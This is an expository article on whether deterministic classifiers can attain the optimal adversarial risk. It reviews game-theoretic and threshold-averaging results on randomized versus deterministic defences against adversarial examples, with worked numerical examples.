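# Whether Deterministic Classifiers Can Attain the Optimal Adversarial Risk

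## Adversarial risk and what an optimal classifier means

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an object to a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Neural networks are very prone to this. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives the example of a picture of a dog that a network could label as a hand-blower after a small perturbation. For the CIFAR datasets, which are standard collections of small colour images, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 as a typical limit on the change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

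Some defences against adversarial attacks use randomness. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) sorts these into defences that add random noise to the input, the weights or an inner layer of a network, and defences that keep several classifiers and draw one at random for each query. The intuition is that an attacker has trouble fooling several models at once. In principle, with every possible classifier available, a deterministic classifier can do as well as a random one when there are two classes, but sometimes cannot when there are three or more.

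In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) find that the literature defines adversarial risk in many slightly different ways, and they attribute incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers to carelessness about these differences.

### The best classifier when nobody attacks

Suppose that inputs x and their true labels y come from a known probability distribution. Nobody has to learn anything from a sample, so the only task is to choose the best rule. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A deterministic classifier f assigns one fixed label to each input, and its risk is its average loss, which is simply its probability of error:

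R(f) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

Here 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the data.

This risk is easy to minimize by choosing, at each x, the label with the highest probability given x. If the two classes are 0 and 1, and η(x) is the probability of label 1 given x, this rule outputs 1 where η(x) > 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. A Bayes classifier is any classifier with the lowest possible risk. There may be several, because either label is equally good where η(x) = 1/2. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) treats the Bayes classifier as unique when such ties have probability zero.

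A randomized classifier h assigns to each input a probability distribution over the labels, and the answer is a random draw from that distribution. (Papers also call it a probabilistic or soft classifier.) Write h(y | x) for the probability that h answers y at x. The expected zero-one loss on the pair (x, y) is then 1 − h(y | x), and the average error at a given x is

1 − Σ h(y | x) P(y | x), with the sum over all labels y.

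The sum is a weighted average of the label probabilities P(y | x), with weights that the designer picks. No weighted average exceeds the largest number in it, so putting all the weight on the most probable label is at least as good as any other choice. If the labels have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at some x, always answering with the first gives an error of 0.3, while answering at random in those proportions gives 0.42.

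This argument holds for any number of classes, and García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) accordingly note in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* that a deterministic Bayes classifier always exists. But the argument requires the error at x to depend only on the classifier's behaviour at x, which is no longer true when an attacker can perturb the input.

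### Adversarial risk

Let the attacker replace each input x by any point x′ within distance ε of it. The number ε is the perturbation radius, and the true label stays y throughout. The adversarial risk of a deterministic classifier is

R(f, ε) = E[ sup 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ], with the supremum over all x′ within ε of x.

The supremum is the worst case over the ball of radius ε around x (or the limit of worse and worse cases, if no single one is worst). A data point therefore counts as an error as soon as one point in its ball gets a wrong label. For a randomized classifier the formula becomes

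R(h, ε) = E[ sup (1 − h(y | x′)) ], with the supremum over the same ball.

The term 1 − h(y | x′) is an average over the random draw of the label. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) write it as an expectation inside the supremum, which means the attacker chooses x′ with full knowledge of h but before the label is drawn. In the threat model of the 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the attacker has the architecture, the gradients and unlimited queries, and lacks only the outcome of the draw. If the expectation were outside the supremum, a classifier that draws one of several fixed rules would have the average of their adversarial risks. That average is never below the lowest of those risks, so drawing at random could not improve on using the best rule.

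Some papers, including *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021), describe the randomness as drawing a whole deterministic classifier rather than a label. This does not change the adversarial risk, because the formula depends only on the probability of each label at each point, and a distribution over classifiers determines those probabilities.

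Every deterministic classifier is also a randomized one, namely one that gives a single label probability 1 at each input. The lowest adversarial risk over randomized classifiers thus cannot exceed the lowest over deterministic ones. The difference is the randomization gap:

gap = (lowest R(f, ε) over deterministic f) − (lowest R(h, ε) over randomized h)

"Lowest" here means the infimum, the greatest number that no classifier's risk falls below. There may be no classifier that reaches it, but one that does is called an adversarial Bayes classifier. The term needs to specify which classifiers are being compared, because the best deterministic classifier can still have a higher adversarial risk than a randomized one.

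Two features of this definition tend to surprise people. The first is that a classifier with no ordinary errors at all can have a high adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog point out that the risk can reach zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart, which is not so under some rival definitions, such as one that counts changes of prediction. The other is that it can matter whether the ball includes its own edge. García Trillos and colleagues take two points of different classes, each with mass 1/2, at a distance of exactly 2ε. If the attacker can reach the edge, both points can arrive at the midpoint and the lowest risk is 1/2. If the attacker must stop short of it, the lowest risk is 0. From here on the ball includes its edge. (The average in the formula also has to exist mathematically, which for some strange classifiers is a real question.)

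### Why choosing point by point fails

For two classes, 0 and 1, let A be the set of inputs where f outputs 1. Awasthi and colleagues write Aᵋ for the set of points within ε of A. A class 0 input counts as an error if it lies in Aᵋ, because the attacker can move it into A. A class 1 input counts as an error if it lies within ε of the complement of A.

Without an attacker, each input x is in either A or its complement, so it contributes either 1 − η(x) or η(x) to the error, and the designer picks the smaller. After the enlargement, the two sets overlap in a band around the boundary of A. An input in that band contributes both terms, which sum to 1, so error under attack is certain there even if the labels are clear-cut. The designer therefore has to consider the whole input space when deciding where to put the boundaries and how many to have.

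Changing a classifier's answer at a single point can raise its adversarial risk without changing its ordinary risk. Suppose the data have a smooth density on the line, and a classifier answers 0 everywhere except at one point z, where it answers 1. Its ordinary risk is the same as that of the classifier that always answers 0, because an input equals z with probability zero. Under attack, however, every class 0 input between z − ε and z + ε can be moved to z and misclassified. Awasthi and colleagues prove a more general result. Let A be the set of points where a classifier answers 1. Some points in A may not belong to any ball of radius ε that fits inside A. Switching the answer to 0 at all such points never raises the adversarial risk.

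The proof that randomness cannot reduce standard risk also fails for adversarial risk. It replaces a random label at x with the most probable one, which does not affect the loss at any other point. Under adversarial risk, the label at x′ affects the worst case for every data point within ε of x′. These points may have different true labels, so changing the label at x′ to protect one can expose another. Randomness may still offer no benefit, but proving that requires a new argument.

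### Two points with masses 0.6 and 0.4

A minimal example has two data points on a line. Class 0 sits at 0 with mass 0.6, class 1 sits at 1 with mass 0.4, and an adversary can move each point by up to ε = 0.6. The first point can therefore land anywhere in [−0.6, 0.6] and the second anywhere in [0.4, 1.6]. These intervals overlap on [0.4, 0.6]. If a classifier labels the rest of each interval correctly, its adversarial risk depends only on how it classifies points in the overlap.

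The natural Bayes rule puts its boundary at 0.5, predicting class 0 below it and class 1 at or above it. It makes no errors on unperturbed points. But the attacker can move the class 0 point to 0.55 and the class 1 point to 0.45, so the rule misclassifies both and its adversarial risk is 1, the maximum.

Now answer 0 on the whole overlap, up to and including 0.6, and 1 beyond it. The class 0 point is safe, since its entire ball has the right label. The class 1 point is lost, and the risk is 0.4. If the classifier answers 1 on the overlap with probability p, and correctly elsewhere in the two balls, then the class 0 point errs with probability p under attack and the class 1 point with probability 1 − p. The risk is

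0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is lowest at p = 0.

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers 0 on the overlap | 0 | 0.4 |
| Answers 1 on the overlap | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fair coin on the overlap | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first four classifiers are Bayes classifiers in the ordinary sense, and their adversarial risks range from 0.4 to 1. The last is a poor classifier by ordinary standards, but it ties for the lowest adversarial risk.

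A random rule whose probability varies across the overlap cannot get below 0.4. Let p be the probability of answering 1 at any single point in the overlap. The attacker can move both data points there, so the risk is at least 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is never below 0.4. Varying the probability only increases the risk, because the attacker moves the class 0 point to where p is highest and the class 1 point to where p is lowest. The boundary at 0.5 is the extreme case, with p equal to 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The randomization gap is therefore zero here. If the masses were equal, every constant p would give a risk of 0.5, so a coin flip would be optimal but no better than a fixed answer.

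### The game between classifier and attacker

Much of the literature treats adversarial risk as the outcome of a zero-sum game in which a defender chooses the classifier and an attacker chooses the attack. The expected error is the defender's loss and the attacker's gain.

A pure strategy is a choice without randomness. For the defender, it is a deterministic classifier, and for the attacker, it is a fixed destination for each labelled input. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the defender draws a classifier or the attacker draws where to send each input. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the other player. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, and it is pure if both strategies are pure.

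If the defender chooses a classifier first and the attacker responds, the defender's error is the highest that any attack can produce against that classifier. The smallest such error over all classifiers is the minimax value, which is the optimal adversarial risk. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender faces a fixed, perturbed data distribution and uses an ordinary Bayes classifier for it. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the defender's error is then at most the minimax value.

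The children's game of matching pennies has a mixed equilibrium but no pure one. Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. With pure strategies, whoever reveals a coin first always loses. If both players toss their coins, each wins half the time and the order no longer matters.

The two-point example does have a pure equilibrium, with value 0.4. If the attacker moves both data points to 0.5, class 0 has mass 0.6 there and class 1 has mass 0.4, so the best any classifier can do is answer 0 and err with probability 0.4. If the defender answers 0 on the whole overlap, no attack can raise the error above 0.4. Neither side can therefore improve by changing its strategy. The earlier attack on the boundary at 0.5, which sent the points to 0.55 and 0.45, was a best response to that particular classifier and produced an error of 1.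 But the defender can reduce the error from that attack to 0 by answering 0 at 0.55 and 1 at 0.45.

Meunier and colleagues show that the attacker gains nothing from randomizing against a fixed classifier, because sending each input to its worst point is as good as any mixture. The attacker needs randomness only when moving first. The defender also gains nothing from randomizing against a fixed attack, because the problem is then ordinary classification, where choosing the best label at each point is enough. If randomness helps the defender, it does so only when the defender moves first, as in adversarial risk.

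### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The lowest adversarial risk is an infimum, which no classifier may attain. Suppose that in the two-point example the defender may use only classifiers that give every label a positive probability, as the usual output layer of a neural network does. Then p can be arbitrarily small but not zero, so the risk can get arbitrarily close to 0.4 without reaching it. Deterministic classifiers on finitely many data points always include an optimal one, because their adversarial risk is the sum of the masses of the points that the attacker can get misclassified, and this sum can take only finitely many values. For continuous data, the existence of an optimal classifier needs proof.

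For a deterministic classifier to achieve the lowest adversarial risk that randomized classifiers allow, the randomization gap must be zero and some deterministic classifier must attain the common infimum. A zero gap alone is not enough, because deterministic classifiers could get arbitrarily close to the infimum without any of them attaining it.

If a pure equilibrium exists, its classifier is optimal even among randomized ones. The equilibrium attack is the worst that this classifier can face, so the classifier's adversarial risk equals its error against that attack. No other deterministic classifier has a lower error against the same attack, and since the attack is fixed, no randomized one does either. Every classifier's adversarial risk is at least its error against this attack, so none has a lower adversarial risk than the equilibrium classifier. The answer to the other two questions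 is then also yes.

An optimal deterministic classifier can exist even when there is no pure equilibrium. In the motivating example of Meunier and colleagues, one class is at 0 with mass 0.5 and the other is at −1 and 1 with mass 0.25 each. If ε = 0.6, the middle point can meet either neighbour, but the neighbours cannot meet each other. The lowest adversarial risk is 0.5, and the classifier that predicts the middle class on all of [−0.6, 0.6] attains it. But if the attacker must send the whole middle mass to one place, it can collide with only one neighbour, and a defender who moves second errs with probability only 0.25. The value therefore depends on who moves first, so there is no pure equilibrium. If the attacker can instead send half the middle mass each way, the value is 0.5 in both orders.

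Whether splitting a point counts as a pure strategy is a matter of convention, and papers differ. The attacker in Pinot and colleagues applies a function, which sends each labelled input to one place. The attacker in Pydi and Jog picks a perturbed distribution for each class, and that distribution may split a point. For two classes, Pydi and Jog prove that a pure equilibrium exists, while Pinot and colleagues, who penalize the attacker for moving inputs, argue that none does and conclude that no deterministic classifier is the most robust against every attack.

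## The case that robust classification needs randomness

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, ask whether any classifier is optimally robust against every attack. They are motivated by applications such as autonomous cars, where errors can do serious harm and it is not enough to defend against each new attack as it is published. They conclude that no deterministic classifier has this robustness, and they propose randomness as the remedy.

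### A game in which attacks have a price

The two classes are −1 and 1. A classifier outputs the sign of a continuous function g, and a point where g is exactly 0 counts as an error for both classes. The data have full support, meaning points of either class can occur anywhere in the input space. An attack moves each labelled input to a single point at most ε away. The attacker knows the classifier and the data distribution, and has unlimited computing power.

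Pinot and colleagues give an example in which the game, with only these rules, has a pure equilibrium. The two classes form bell curves on a line, class −1 on the left and class 1 on the right, and the classifier's boundary is midway between them. The attacker moves every point by the full ε towards the boundary. If the curves start far enough apart, the midpoint is still the best boundary for the perturbed data, so the defender has no reason to change it, and the attacker can't cause any more errors against it. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial and pathological because the attacker moves points even when it gains nothing by doing so. In the car example, it would alter every image the camera might receive.

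They therefore make the attacker pay. Its payoff becomes

expected error − λ Ω, with λ between 0 and 1,

where Ω is one of two penalties. The mass penalty is the share of points that the attack moves, and it stands for a limit on the number of queries an attacker can send. The norm penalty is the average distance that the attack moves them. A well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner has a similar term in its objective.

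The mass penalty changes what the defender minimizes. A misclassified point gives the attacker 1 without any effort. A correctly classified point within ε of a wrong answer gives 1 − λ, and all other points give nothing. The attacker's highest payoff against a deterministic classifier h is thus

R(h) + (1 − λ)(R(h, ε) − R(h)) = λ R(h) + (1 − λ) R(h, ε),

a weighted average of the ordinary risk and the adversarial risk. It equals the adversarial risk only when λ = 0.

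### Why each best reply undoes the other

Pinot and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the game has no pure equilibrium for any λ between 0 and 1, under either penalty. They take an arbitrary classifier and the attacker's best reply to it, then show that the classifier is not a best reply to that attack.

Suppose the inputs lie on a line, and the classifier answers 1 to the right of 0 and −1 to the left. Class 1 points in the strip between 0 and ε are classified correctly but are within the attacker's reach, so the attacker moves all of them out. Under the mass penalty, they may land anywhere across the boundary. Under the norm penalty, which grows with distance, they go to the nearest point of the boundary. The attacker leaves the class −1 points in the strip where they are, because they are already misclassified and moving them would only incur a penalty. After the attack, the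 strip holds only class −1 points, so the defender does better by switching the answer there from 1 to −1.

That switch in turn makes the attack suboptimal. The class 1 points that start in the strip are now misclassified without being moved, so the attacker incurs a penalty for moving them and gains nothing. Under the mass penalty, the attacker was also moving class −1 points into the strip from the left, and these are now classified correctly there. The attacker has to change the attack, and the defender can then improve the classifier again.

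The penalty for moving points can be tiny, but it must be positive. An attacker who faces no penalty can push class 1 points from further right into the emptied strip, even though the classifier will still label them correctly. The bell-curve equilibrium depends on these moves, which gain the attacker nothing.

The proof needs full support to guarantee that some class −1 points are in the strip. It also assumes that the classifier has a boundary. If label 1 is more probable at every input, an attacker gains nothing against a classifier that always predicts 1, and that classifier is also the best response to an attacker who does nothing. This is a pure equilibrium, which the theorem as stated does not exclude.

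Pinot and colleagues conclude that a transferable attack, which works against many classifiers, always does strictly worse than an attack on a known classifier, because the attacker must commit to it before seeing the classifier. This conclusion also requires both players to have optimal strategies, since the attacker's values in the two cases can be equal even when no strategy attains them. They also conclude that adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a classifier on attacks computed against its current version, can never give a perfect defence, because a different attack is optimal after training.

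### A mixture that beats its own starting point

In the second theorem, let h₁ be any deterministic classifier, φ the attacker's best reply to h₁, and h₂ the defender's best reply to φ. A mixture uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. Pinot and colleagues claim that, under the mass penalty, this mixture has strictly lower worst-case adversarial risk than h₁ for every α strictly between max(λ, 1 − λ) and 1.

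In the proof, h₂ differs from h₁ only in the strip on one side of the boundary. On the line, h₂ outputs −1 between 0 and ε and agrees with h₁ everywhere else. For λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8, the table gives the attacker's payoff per point, after subtracting the penalty for any move, in each group where that payoff might change.

| Points | Payoff against h₁ | Payoff against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, in the strip | 0.7 | 0.7 |
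| Class −1, in the strip | 1 | 0.8 |
| Class 1, up to ε beyond the strip | 0 | 0 |
| Class −1, left of 0 and able to reach the strip | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Class 1 points in the strip are as vulnerable as before, because the attacker can still move them to the left of 0, where both classifiers output −1. Moving class 1 points from just beyond the strip into it now produces an error with probability 0.2, but the penalty for moving them is 0.3, so the attacker doesn't. All of the improvement comes from class −1, which gains 0.2 per point in both groups, or 1 − α per point in general.

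Much of this depends on penalizing the attacker for each move. A randomized answer gives many attacks only a small chance of success, so a penalized attacker will not make them. As λ falls towards 0, α has to approach 1, and the guaranteed improvement vanishes. With no penalty, the benefit from mixing would be (1 − α)(A − B), where A is the mass of class −1 points on the left that can reach the strip and B is the mass of class 1 points just beyond it. Whenever A is greater than B, the best choice is α = 0, which means using h₂ every time.

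Pinot and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the norm penalty. In this version, h₂ switches the predicted class in only part of the strip and leaves a margin of width δ, so class 1 points beyond the strip must move at least δ to reach the switched part. The condition on α becomes α > max(1 − λδ, λ(ε − δ)).

A drawing of scattered points also illustrates the idea. An attacker can fool the ordinary Bayes classifier on 8 of them. Adversarial training prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, which leaves 7. With a half-and-half mixture, 6 of the original attacks succeed only half the time, and so do 3 new ones, for an average of 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successful attacks. The mixture therefore beats this one adversarially trained classifier, though some other deterministic classifier might do better on the same points.

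Pinot and colleagues derive a training method, Boosted Adversarial Training, from the theorem. It trains h₁ adversarially, generates adversarial examples against h₁, and then trains h₂ on those examples in the ordinary way. In their main experiments the mixture uses h₂ with probability 0.2, and they report higher accuracy under attack than for adversarial training alone. They say the theorem ensures that the mixture is at least as good as h₁, but the theorem is about exact best replies, which trained networks and practical attacks only approximate. They acknowledge that their method gives no certified accuracy.

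### An equilibrium when both sides randomize

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A year later Meunier and colleagues, including Pinot, answered the question for a game in which attacks carry no penalty.

The original version of their motivating example uses the three points at −1, 0 and 1 from before, with ε = 1 and only two classifiers. The middle point belongs to class −1 and the outer points to class 1. One classifier outputs 1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies one outer point, so each has an ordinary risk of 1/4. Under attack, each has a risk of 1, because the attacker can move the middle point to where the classifier outputs 1 and the correctly classified outer point to 0, where the classifier outputs −1.

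If the defender picks one of the two classifiers with a fair coin, the attacker has to guess which way to send the middle point. It guesses wrong half the time, so the adversarial risk falls to 3/4. If the attacker sends half the middle mass each way, the error is 3/4 whichever classifier the defender uses, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. The example works only if the defender is restricted to these two classifiers, because always answering −1 has an adversarial risk of 1/2, lower than the mixture's.

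The general theorem covers any number of classes. The defender chooses a probability distribution over a set Θ of classifiers, such as all the parameter settings of a neural network. The attacker chooses a distribution of perturbed data by moving labelled points at most ε, and may split the mass at a point among several destinations. Let V be the lowest adversarial risk that a mixture of classifiers from Θ can approach, and let D be the largest error that the attacker can guarantee by committing first. D is never greater than V, and the difference V − D is called the duality gap. Meunier and colleagues prove that this gap is zero if the loss satisfies some mild conditions.

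The proof applies a minimax theorem by Fan, which gives conditions under which the order of moves does not matter:

- The payoff has to be linear in each player's strategy, or at least convex for the defender and concave for the attacker. Expected loss is linear in both, because a mixture of two strategies earns the corresponding average of their payoffs.
- The attacker's strategies must form a convex and compact set. They do so because the attacker can mix any two attacks, and because every sequence of attacks has a subsequence that converges to a permitted attack. No mass can escape to infinity, since no point moves by more than ε.
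- The payoff must be upper semicontinuous in the attack, which means that the limit of a sequence of attacks does at least as much damage as the sequence does in the limit. For the zero-one loss with two classes this holds if every classifier in Θ is the sign of a continuous function and a value of exactly 0 counts as an error. If every point in a convergent sequence is misclassified, its limit is then misclassified too.

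Deterministic classifiers do not generally satisfy the first condition, because for two given classifiers there is usually no third whose loss is the average of theirs at every point. Meunier and colleagues note, however, that if Θ and the loss are both convex, the duality gap is zero for deterministic classifiers too. They consider this of little relevance, since earlier work had proved that no convex loss is a good substitute for the zero-one loss under attack.

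The theorem also gives the attacker a strategy that attains D. The defender may only be able to get close to V, but for every δ > 0 some mixture has an adversarial risk within δ of D, so an approximate equilibrium always exists. An exact equilibrium requires a mixture that attains V. Meunier and colleagues show that one exists if Θ is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, meaning that the loss cannot jump up in the limit as the parameters converge. The zero-one loss of a neural network usually violates lower semicontinuity, because as the parameters vary, a correct answer can come closer and closer to the boundary and become an error when it reaches it. With finitely many classifiers, an exact equilibrium always exists.

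V can equal D whether or not some deterministic classifier does just as well, so a zero duality gap does not imply a positive randomization gap. But the theorem does give a way to compute the randomization gap. If the attacker commits first, a randomizing defender does no better than a deterministic one, so D is the same for both. Since V = D, the randomization gap within Θ is the duality gap of the game in which the defender must be deterministic, which is the amount that defender loses by having to move first.

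Meunier and colleagues also give algorithms for finding the best mixture of L given classifiers on a finite sample. The first repeatedly computes an attack on the current mixture and shifts weight away from the classifiers that do badly against it. After T rounds, the best mixture found is within 2δ + 2√(L/T) of the optimum for the zero-one loss, where δ here bounds the error in evaluating the worst attack. Finding the worst attack exactly is usually NP-hard, so the guarantee assumes a procedure that approximates it.

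### How far the claims reached

Both papers give practical advice that is broader than their theorems. Pinot and colleagues state in their abstract that "any deterministic classifier can be outperformed by a randomized one", and they conclude that randomized defences are more efficient than deterministic ones. Both statements omit the condition that the attacker is penalized for moving points. The word "any" is also easy to misread. The theorem gives a mixture that beats each deterministic classifier, but different classifiers may need different mixtures, and the proof does not produce one that beats them all. Pinot and colleagues also claim that no deterministic defence is proof against every attack. That claim rests on the absence of an equilibrium, which does not by itself rule out a deterministic classifier with the lowest adversarial risk.

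Meunier and colleagues describe their algorithms as ways to build an "optimally robust randomized classifier", by which they mean the best mixture of the classifiers in Θ. A deterministic classifier outside Θ can be better, as in their three-point example. From the zero duality gap they infer that randomized strategies "could substantially improve robustness to adversarial examples". They are more careful in their discussion, where they say that an optimal deterministic classifier always exists if the classes are far enough apart, and that nobody had yet established exactly when randomization is necessary.

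In later work, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite both papers in support of the intuition that randomized classifiers are more robust than deterministic ones. They say that the equilibrium theorem makes "a strong case for probabilistic classifiers", while noting that the attacker in the 2020 paper incurs a penalty. They then ask how a practitioner should reconcile the two papers with seemingly conflicting proofs that deterministic classifiers can reach the optimal adversarial risk. Part of their answer is that those proofs allow very large sets of classifiers, such as all measurable ones, while practitioners choose from much smaller families.

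## The case that deterministic classifiers suffice with two classes

The conflict between these results disappears when there are two classes and the attacker is not penalized for moving points, because every randomized classifier then has a deterministic counterpart whose adversarial risk is no higher. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) prove this by constructing a classifier that predicts 1 exactly where the randomized classifier's probability of predicting 1 exceeds a fixed threshold.

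### One deterministic classifier for each threshold

Let the classes be 0 and 1, and let h(x) be the probability that a randomized classifier outputs 1 at x. With only two classes, h(x) fully determines the distribution of the output at x. For any t between 0 and 1, the threshold classifier h_t outputs 1 where h(x) > t and 0 elsewhere. As t rises, the region where h_t outputs 1 shrinks, and at t = 1 it outputs 0 everywhere.

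The theorem is that the adversarial risk of h is the average of the adversarial risks of its threshold classifiers:

R(h, ε) = ∫ R(h_t, ε) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

An average cannot be smaller than everything it averages, so at least one t satisfies R(h_t, ε) ≤ R(h, ε).

### The proof

For any number a between 0 and 1,

a = ∫ 1{a > t} dt, again with t from 0 to 1,

because the integrand is 1 for t below a and 0 for t above it. Mathematicians call this the layer-cake representation, since it builds up a height from thin horizontal layers.

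Take an input x of class 0. The classifier errs when it answers 1, so the attacker looks for the point in the ball where h is highest. The loss under attack is the supremum of h over the ball, S(x), and the layer-cake formula turns it into the integral of 1{S(x) > t}. Now S(x) exceeds t exactly when h(x′) > t for at least one x′ in the ball, which means that the attacker can reach a point where h_t answers 1. Therefore

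sup h(x′) = ∫ sup 1{h(x′) > t} dt,

with both suprema over the ball around x. The left side is the loss of h under attack, and the right side is the average loss of the threshold classifiers under attack.

For an input of class 1, the error probability at x′ is 1 − h(x′), so the attacker looks for low values of h. Let I(x) be the infimum of h over the ball. The loss under attack is 1 − I(x), which is the length of the interval of thresholds above I(x):

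1 − I(x) = ∫ 1{t > I(x)} dt.

The attacker beats h_t if some x′ in the ball has h(x′) ≤ t. Such a point exists whenever t is above I(x), and none exists when t is below it. At t = I(x), the attack succeeds if h attains its infimum in the ball, even though 1{t > I(x)} is 0. For each input, the indicator of a successful attack therefore differs from 1{t > I(x)} at no more than one value of t, which does not affect the integral over t. The loss of h is again the average loss of the h_t.

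The last step is to average over the data. Because all the quantities are nonnegative, Tonelli's theorem allows swapping the average over inputs with the average over t, which gives the formula for R(h, ε).

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state the theorem as an inequality, in which R(h, ε) is at least the average, and claim equality only if h is continuous or takes finitely many values. The inequality is enough for the conclusion, but equality holds for every h whose adversarial risk is well defined, because the exceptional t never affects the integral.

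The randomization gap is therefore zero for two classes if the designer may use any measurable classifier, because thresholding a measurable function yields a measurable classifier. If some h attains the lowest adversarial risk, then h_t attains it too for almost every t, since no h_t can have a lower risk than h and their average risk is no higher. This argument does not show that such an h exists. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) also use graph theory to prove that the gap is zero for finitely many data points.

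### Three checks

In the two-point example with masses 0.6 and 0.4, the fair coin on the overlap has a risk of 0.5. Its threshold classifier outputs 1 on the overlap when t is below 1/2, for a risk of 0.6, and 0 otherwise, for a risk of 0.4. Each case covers half of the thresholds, so the average risk is also 0.5. With equal masses, all three risks would be the same, so the deterministic counterpart may only tie, although Gnecco Heredia and colleagues write in their abstract that it "outperforms" the randomized classifier.

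Thresholding h at 1/2, which always gives the label to which h assigns the higher probability, can increase the risk. If h is 0.7 on the overlap, its risk is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. A threshold of 1/2 makes the answer there always 1, which raises the risk to 0.6, while any t from 0.7 upwards lowers it to 0.4. The theorem guarantees that a good threshold exists, but which threshold is good depends on the data and on ε.

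The argument also fits the three-point example of Meunier and colleagues, where a fair coin between two classifiers reduced the adversarial risk from 1 to 3/4. The coin gives label 1 probability 1/2 below −1/2 and above 1/2, and probability 0 in between. Thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that outputs 1 on both outer regions. The attacker can make every point an error for this classifier, so its risk is 1. Thresholds above 1/2 give the classifier that never outputs 1, which has risk 1/2. The two risks average to 3/4, the risk of the mixture, and the better classifier is the constant one that already beat the mixture.

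### Why the attacker loses nothing

A designer can implement h by drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering with h_t, because h_t answers 1 at x with probability h(x). So every two-class randomized classifier is equivalent to a random draw from its own threshold classifiers.

Choosing at random among deterministic classifiers reduces the risk below their average only if the attacker needs different points to fool different classifiers. With threshold classifiers, the attacker doesn't need different points, because the regions where they output 1 are nested. For a class 0 input, moving to where h is highest in the ball fools every threshold classifier that the attacker could fool from that input. (If h has no highest value in the ball, a point where h is close to its supremum fools nearly all of them.) For a class 1 input, moving to where h is lowest does the same. The attacker doesn't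 know the threshold t, but would choose the same attack for any t.

### An earlier route through perimeters

The same averaging argument appeared in a different vocabulary two years before. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, start from a set A where a deterministic classifier answers 1. They split its adversarial risk into two parts:

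R(A, ε) = ordinary risk + ε Per(A).

The second term, ε Per(A), is the probability of drawing a point that the classifier gets right but the attacker can turn into an error. These are the class 0 points outside A but near it, and the class 1 points inside A but near its edge. They form a strip on either side of the boundary, so Per(A) behaves like a perimeter, weighted by the data. Minimizing adversarial risk then resembles the image-processing problem of fitting a region to an image while keeping the region's outline short.

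The next step also comes from image processing. Bungert and colleagues replace sets with functions u that can take any value from 0 to 1, and replace the perimeter with total variation, which adds up how much u can rise or fall within distance ε of the data points. This makes the problem convex, meaning that the average of two candidates is also a candidate and scores no worse than the average of their scores. The new objective equals the adversarial risk of the randomized classifier that answers 1 with probability u(x).

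A coarea formula connects randomized classifiers back to deterministic ones. It expresses the total variation of u as the integral over t of the perimeters of the sets where u ≥ t. Bungert and colleagues deduce from it that if u is optimal, almost every one of these sets is optimal too. They work with open balls and use the argument mainly to prove that an optimal set exists. But it also means a designer can solve the convex problem over randomized classifiers, then threshold the solution to get a deterministic classifier that is just as good.

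### Randomized ensembles become weighted votes

Suppose a randomized ensemble has M members and draws member m with probability p_m. With two classes, h(x) is the total probability of the members that answer 1 at x. The threshold classifier h_t therefore runs all the members, weights each vote by p_m, and answers 1 if the total weight for 1 is above t. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that boosting, a standard way of combining classifiers, can learn weighted votes of this kind.

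Since h takes at most 2^M values, there are only finitely many different votes to consider, and the integral becomes a finite sum. With equal weights there are just M of them, apart from the one at t = 1 that never answers 1. For three equally likely members, the ensemble's adversarial risk is the average of three risks: that of answering 1 if at least one member does, if at least two do, and if all three do. Unequal weights change the shares. A two-member ensemble that uses its members with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has a risk of

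0.2 R(either answers 1) + 0.6 R(first member alone) + 0.2 R(both answer 1).

The improvement from voting can be large. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points in the plane and ε = 1. Class 1 is at (0, 1) with mass 1/2, and class 0 is at (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2) with mass 1/6 each. Two linear classifiers each assign class 1 to one side of a line, and the two lines are mirror images. Both classifiers are robust at the class 1 point, and each is robust at one of the upper class 0 points but not the other. At the lowest point, the attacker can fool either classifier, but no single move fools both.

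| Rule | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| Either linear classifier alone | 1/3 |
| Fair coin between the two | 1/4 |
| Answer 1 if at least one does | 1/2 |
| Answer 1 only if both do | 0 |

No linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, so choosing between the two classifiers by coin flip improves on every single linear classifier. Predicting class 1 only when both classifiers do lowers the risk further, because the attacker cannot move any class 0 point to a place where both predict 1. The region where this rule predicts class 1 is a wedge, which no single linear classifier can produce.

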